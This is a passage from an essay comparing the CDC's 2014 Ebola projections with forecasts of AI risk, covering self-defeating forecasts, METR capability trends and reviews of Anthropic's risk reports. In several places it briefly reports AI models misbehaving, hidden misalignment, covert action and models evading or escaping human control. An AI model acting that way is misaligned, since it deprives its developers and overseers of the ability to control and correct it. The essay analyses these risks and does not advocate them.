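Most of the money came later. Ten countries had given about $2.2 billion by March 2015, including $1.05 billion from the United States. But Obama's earlier pledge equaled nearly three-quarters of the American total.

*Ebola in West Africa*, an article on the CDC's role in the epidemic, calls the model "key to increasing the speed and scale" of the response. The clearest documented example of its influence is the plan to build treatment units across Liberia. Nyenswah and colleagues list the CDC's projections, the rapid rise in cases and the spread to every county among the reasons for that plan. The plan called for 27 units with more than 2,000 beds. Partners built 25, but three never opened and many stood largely empty. Jeremy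 Konyndyk, who ran the Ebola response at the US aid agency USAID, also said models were one reason officials expected beds to end the epidemic. He still thought the approach was right on balance, since nobody could know where the disease would break out next.

The published figure had more chance to make a difference in Sierra Leone than in Liberia. *Harnessing Case Isolation and Ring Vaccination to Control Ebola* estimates that control efforts were scaled up on 5 September in Liberia but only on 8 October in Sierra Leone, two weeks after the CDC published. Cases in Sierra Leone peaked in November. Britain supported many of the new beds there, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Don’t treat worst-case scenarios as facts* (2014) describes a 2 October article which reported that Britain's international development secretary was shocked by the 1.4 million estimate. That reaction is suggestive,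 but it doesn't show that the estimate led Britain to send more help or to send it sooner.

The projection was meant partly to influence policymakers. CDC leaders had asked Meltzer how bad the epidemic could get if nobody did anything. Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models* quotes him as saying of policymakers, "We needed them to know that we could see millions of people infected." He defended giving a single number by citing a story in which President Lyndon Johnson supposedly told an economist that "ranges are for cattle". Neil Ferguson, a member of WHO's Ebola response team, told The Economist that one aim of the projections was "to wake up the world".

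The press mostly led with the largest number. KFF's *Media Sources Continue To Report On CDC, WHO Estimates Of Ebola's Spread* lists the headlines of 23 September. Politico's included the words "worst case scenario", but a Reuters headline presented the projection as a forecast: "U.S. forecasts more than 500,000 Ebola cases in West Africa". Columbia Journalism Review criticised such coverage for treating the worst case as probable, though it credited The New York Times with explaining in its second paragraph that the scenarios were hypothetical. The review also misread the CDC paper, calling 8,000 cases by 30 September the best case and 21,000 the worst, when these were the same projection before and after adding unreported cases.

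In November, Frieden told a Senate hearing that "we don't think the projections from over the summer will come to pass," Global News reported. He again gave no new estimate of the total. He credited the US agencies, the wider world and, "most importantly", the affected countries and communities. The same day, the Pentagon said it would build 10 treatment units in Liberia instead of 17.

### The cost of delay

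The scenarios in the CDC's paper can be used to check how much a response could have achieved. In one, Liberia starts to expand its treatment units on 23 September, and the share of patients in them rises slowly at first, to 13% in the first month and 25% in the second. Meltzer and colleagues also modeled the same response starting one and two months later. All three scenarios cover only Liberia.

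| Start of the response | Highest number of reported cases per day |
|---|---|
| 23 September | 1,335 |
| 23 October | 4,178 |
| 22 November | 10,184, still rising on 20 January |

Even with the earliest start to the response, the CDC's model projected more than 9,000 new cases a week in Liberia. According to The Economist, the actual epidemic levelled off in October at around 1,000 new cases a week in all three countries combined.

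The paper doesn't give total cases for these scenarios. A rough calculation from its isolation shares and transmission risks gives between 70,000 and 100,000 Liberian cases by 20 January if the response started on the earliest date, compared with about 530,000 if nothing changed. Liberia had reported 8,478. Under the model's assumptions, the planned response therefore accounts for more than 80% of the difference between the no-change figure and the reported count.

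That percentage makes the plan look better than it was, because when cases grow exponentially, even a modest slowdown prevents most of the cases projected for the end of the period. The no-change projection was about 62 times the reported count. The planned response would have cut it by a factor of five to eight, still leaving Liberia with roughly eight to twelve times as many cases as it reported.

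A faster response could explain the rest if it began about a month before the CDC published. In the paper's other scenario, isolation starts to increase on 24 August, and the same rough calculation gives 6,000 to 8,000 cases, close to what Liberia reported. An early start is plausible because the Red Cross had been collecting bodies in Monrovia since late July, and in August Liberia declared its state of emergency and MSF opened its large unit.

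But an error in the growth rate would also explain much of it. If cases had grown at the slower rate Liberia reported in September, even the no-change figure would have been about a sixth as large. Nobody measured how many patients were isolated in August and September, so we can't choose between these explanations. If the early response explains it, most of the credit in Liberia belongs to people who acted before the 1.4 million figure was public.

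## What does the case show about forecasts of AI risk?

Frieden said the CDC published its projection partly to make sure it didn't come true. A prediction is self-defeating if it becomes less likely to come true because people act on it. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe can be self-defeating too, since companies and governments that believe one have a reason to prevent the catastrophe.

### Can a forecast be accurate if people act on it?

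Suppose a catastrophe has a 60% chance of happening if nobody warns of it, and people take more precautions when they hear a higher forecast. Each percentage point of forecast risk lowers the true risk by half a point. A forecast of 60% will be wrong, because the precautions lower the true risk to 30%. But a forecast of 40% will be right, because the precautions lower the true risk by 20 points, to 40%.

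The figure 0.4 is called a fixed point because stating a risk of 0.4 makes the true risk 0.4. In 1954 Herbert Simon and, in a separate paper, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that an accurate public prediction exists as long as people's reaction varies continuously with the prediction. As a reader explained in a comment on the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, if you plot the true risk against the stated risk, an unbroken curve has to cross the line on which the two are equal.

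If the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no accurate forecast to give. Suppose governments ignore any stated risk below 0.5, but at 0.5 or above they launch an emergency programme that cuts the true risk from 0.6 to 0.1. Every possible forecast is then wrong, because the true risk is 0.6 if the stated risk is below 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise. Pausing the training of an AI model is an all-or-nothing decision of this kind. If the forecaster doesn't know where the threshold lies, the expected reaction changes gradually with the stated risk, so a forecast can match the risk expected after it is published.

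Even when an accurate figure exists, it may not be the most useful one to publish. In the first example, a forecast of 40% leaves the risk at 40%, while a forecast of 100% would cut it to 10%. A forecaster who cares about the outcome therefore has a motive to exaggerate, at least until people learn to discount the forecasts. The essay suggests that a similar motive makes climate scientists more alarming in the popular media than in their papers.

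The essay recommends making forecasts conditional on the response, particularly for AI. In the threshold example, a forecaster could say that the risk is 60% if governments do nothing and 10% if they launch the programme. Both figures stay accurate whatever governments decide. The essay also argues that some of the disagreement about AI risk comes from people assuming different responses without saying so. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimates show how hard such numbers are to compare. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that a reasonable figure to give governments would be a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and also that the risk is actually more than 50%. He doesn't specify in either quotation what governments or companies would do.

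A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs and someone can tell that it did. The CDC's June 2026 projection gave results for several levels of isolation, but nobody knows which level the DRC reached. A forecast that depends on society "taking AI risk seriously" would have the same problem. Conditional forecasts also don't measure the effect of a response. If governments imposed strict rules on AI only after it had caused serious harm, the risk could be higher in cases with strict rules than in cases without them, even if the rules helped.

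### Sleepwalk bias

In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster. One of his examples was Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution. Schubert suggested that the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it, and because people confuse predictions with warnings. In his terms, a prediction is what the speaker would bet on, and a warning describes what will happen unless someone acts. The CDC's projection of 550,000 cases was a warning in this sense, although Reuters reported it as a prediction.

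Schubert thought the bias gave some reason to be less pessimistic about human extinction, though other considerations could outweigh it. He also pointed out that optimistic predictions can make themselves wrong by persuading people to stop working on the problem. His evidence for the bias was a handful of disasters that didn't happen. A proper test would need a representative sample of warnings, including those that people heard but didn't act on.

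The Ebola case suggests that people are more likely to respond to a danger they can see. Liberian communities usually changed their behaviour after a neighbour caught the virus. Similarly, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after a wave of incidents in which AI models misbehaved. If a dangerous AI system gave no such early signs, it would be much less safe to assume that people would respond in time.

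### Has AI progress slowed?

If the 1.4 million projection was simply a bad forecast, one lesson is to distrust exponential growth extended far into the future. The best-known exponential in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

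Unlike the CDC's projection, which was too high, an extrapolation of AI progress would have been too low. In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of tasks AI systems could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a length of one hour would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the 27 hours that METR found.

Reanalyses of the data also give a fairly similar growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes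 are about equally hard for AI, so a model's horizon could rise through that range with little improvement in the model. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The best models' horizons had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks shouldn't explain the growth since then.

It is much less clear whether the trend describes ordinary work, because METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

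Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths Naam estimated from METR's trend were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half at METR's current rate. More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the lag will keep growing. Naam also discusses the objection that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, may be far ahead of both companies.

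Clustered contacts and changes in behaviour were specific reasons to expect an Ebola epidemic to slow. AI progress could instead speed itself up, because AI models now do some of the research that produces better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

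The Ebola case is a good reason to ask what might slow AI progress, but it is weak evidence that anything will, and it doesn't show that growth has already stopped.

### From capability to harm

The CDC projected the number of Ebola cases, which is a direct measure of harm. METR's curve tracks what AI models can do, so even a perfect forecast of it would not give the probability of a catastrophe. That probability also depends on what goals the models have, whether safeguards stop the models, and how much access and authority people give them. Cotra describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent, with no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

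A forecast of harm gives people a reason to prevent it, while a forecast of rapid progress may attract investors and competitors, which would make that progress more likely. A scenario that predicts both rapid progress and catastrophe could therefore be right about the progress and wrong about the catastrophe, so its accuracy about progress would be poor evidence that the catastrophe will happen.

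### Past false alarms

If the CDC's projection of 1.4 million cases was a successful warning, then an AI catastrophe that doesn't happen won't necessarily discredit the people who warned of it. The obvious objection is that this reasoning could excuse any failed forecast.

Forecasters should be able to excuse a wrong prediction by pointing to the response only if the response was large enough and early enough to matter. Liberia's safe burials meet that standard, but the American treatment units that opened after cases had fallen don't. Someone who warns that a particular AI model will cause a disaster if released unchanged can't use this excuse if the developer releases it unchanged and nothing happens.

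Other warnings give no date. The blogger Scott Alexander defends these in an essay read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). In his example, a doctor warns a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because it might be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine, and the same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that "this might happen now" isn't a failed prediction each time it doesn't happen.

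Suppose the doctor is 90% sure that the drug becomes lethal at one of ten increasing doses, each equally likely. The first dose then has a 9% chance of killing the patient. If the first five doses turn out to be false alarms, the doctor should be less sure that the drug is dangerous in that range, at 82%, but the chance that the next dose kills rises to 16%.

If a doctor started out only 10% sure, five safe doses would lower that belief to about 5%, and the risk of the next dose would stay at about 1%. Most of the doctors' disagreement therefore comes from what they believed at the start. Similarly, people who doubt that AI has a dangerous level of capability can accept Alexander's logic and remain unworried, but they would still be wrong to treat a series of harmless models as proof that the next one is safe.

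### Why has there been no AI catastrophe?

Separating the effect of the response from other causes is already difficult in AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger of misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very capable of covert action, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It rated the risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

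In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers agreed that the risk was probably low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the effectiveness of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

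The reason there has been no AI catastrophe so far matters, because limited capability protects people only until the models improve. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, Anthropic's models are more like a district that the virus hasn't reached than one where isolation has worked. The absence of a catastrophe would then be little evidence about how well safeguards work, and people who warned about AI couldn't credit the response for it either.

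METR had reached a similar verdict about an earlier risk, that a model would automate research and development. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low, because later evidence indicated that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk low, this time for Anthropic's July models, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

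### Are AI forecasters predicting or warning?

Many people who forecast AI risk are also warning about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors presented AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025, as their best guess about how AI might develop. In their latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI system able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also call for a pause in frontier AI development, so, like the CDC, they are urging people to take action that their forecast assumes won't happen.

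The condition appears in the text but not in the title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In 2014 it was mostly the press that dropped the condition. OpenAI and Anthropic have already slowed some training, and if 2027 passes without such a system, people will disagree about whether that was "substantial" enough to void the forecast.

*The Problem*, by Bensinger and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also contains both a conditional forecast and an apparently unconditional one. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, and say that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. But they also write that laboratories are building technology that is "likely to cause human extinction", which reads as a forecast of what will happen.

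Lifland and colleagues have been open about their errors. Less than three months before the November update, even their model's fastest forecast gave a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as they now infer from METR's assessment. They estimate that this speedup is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Naam scored the same scenario and found it far too fast, with task lengths more than 110 times those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data. Both results could be correct, because the first concerns the pace of research at Anthropic and Naam's concerns the length of tasks that AI completes reliably at OpenAI and Google. Neither result tests whether the scenario is right about catastrophe.

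### Where the comparison is weak

The CDC's modellers had data from earlier Ebola outbreaks, although those data disagreed. Nobody has observed a superintelligent AI, so there is no record for estimating how often one would escape control. Regular case counts also let modellers check an Ebola forecast within weeks. Time horizons and incident reports are available for AI, but nobody knows how either translates into a risk of catastrophe.

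Health workers knew what would end the Ebola epidemic, and the CDC could estimate how many patients they had to isolate. AI safety has no remedy with a comparable target, so anyone making a conditional forecast for AI has to estimate both whether people will respond and whether the response will work. The Ebola response could also start late and still save many lives, whereas human extinction would leave no chance to correct a mistake.

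Extinction would also leave no one to judge the forecast. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) describes one civilisation that deflects incoming asteroids and another that ignores them. The second either survives and considers its policy a success, or dies and can't evaluate it. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1%, about 60% of such civilisations would still exist after 50 years, and none of the survivors would have seen the policy fail.

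Nobody could confirm a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to do it, and survival is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave extinction a modest probability. Researchers can score predictions about the steps along the way, such as how fast AI capabilities grow, whether models evade control in tests, and whether governments act. A forecaster could be right about all of these and still be wrong about whether the last step leads to extinction.
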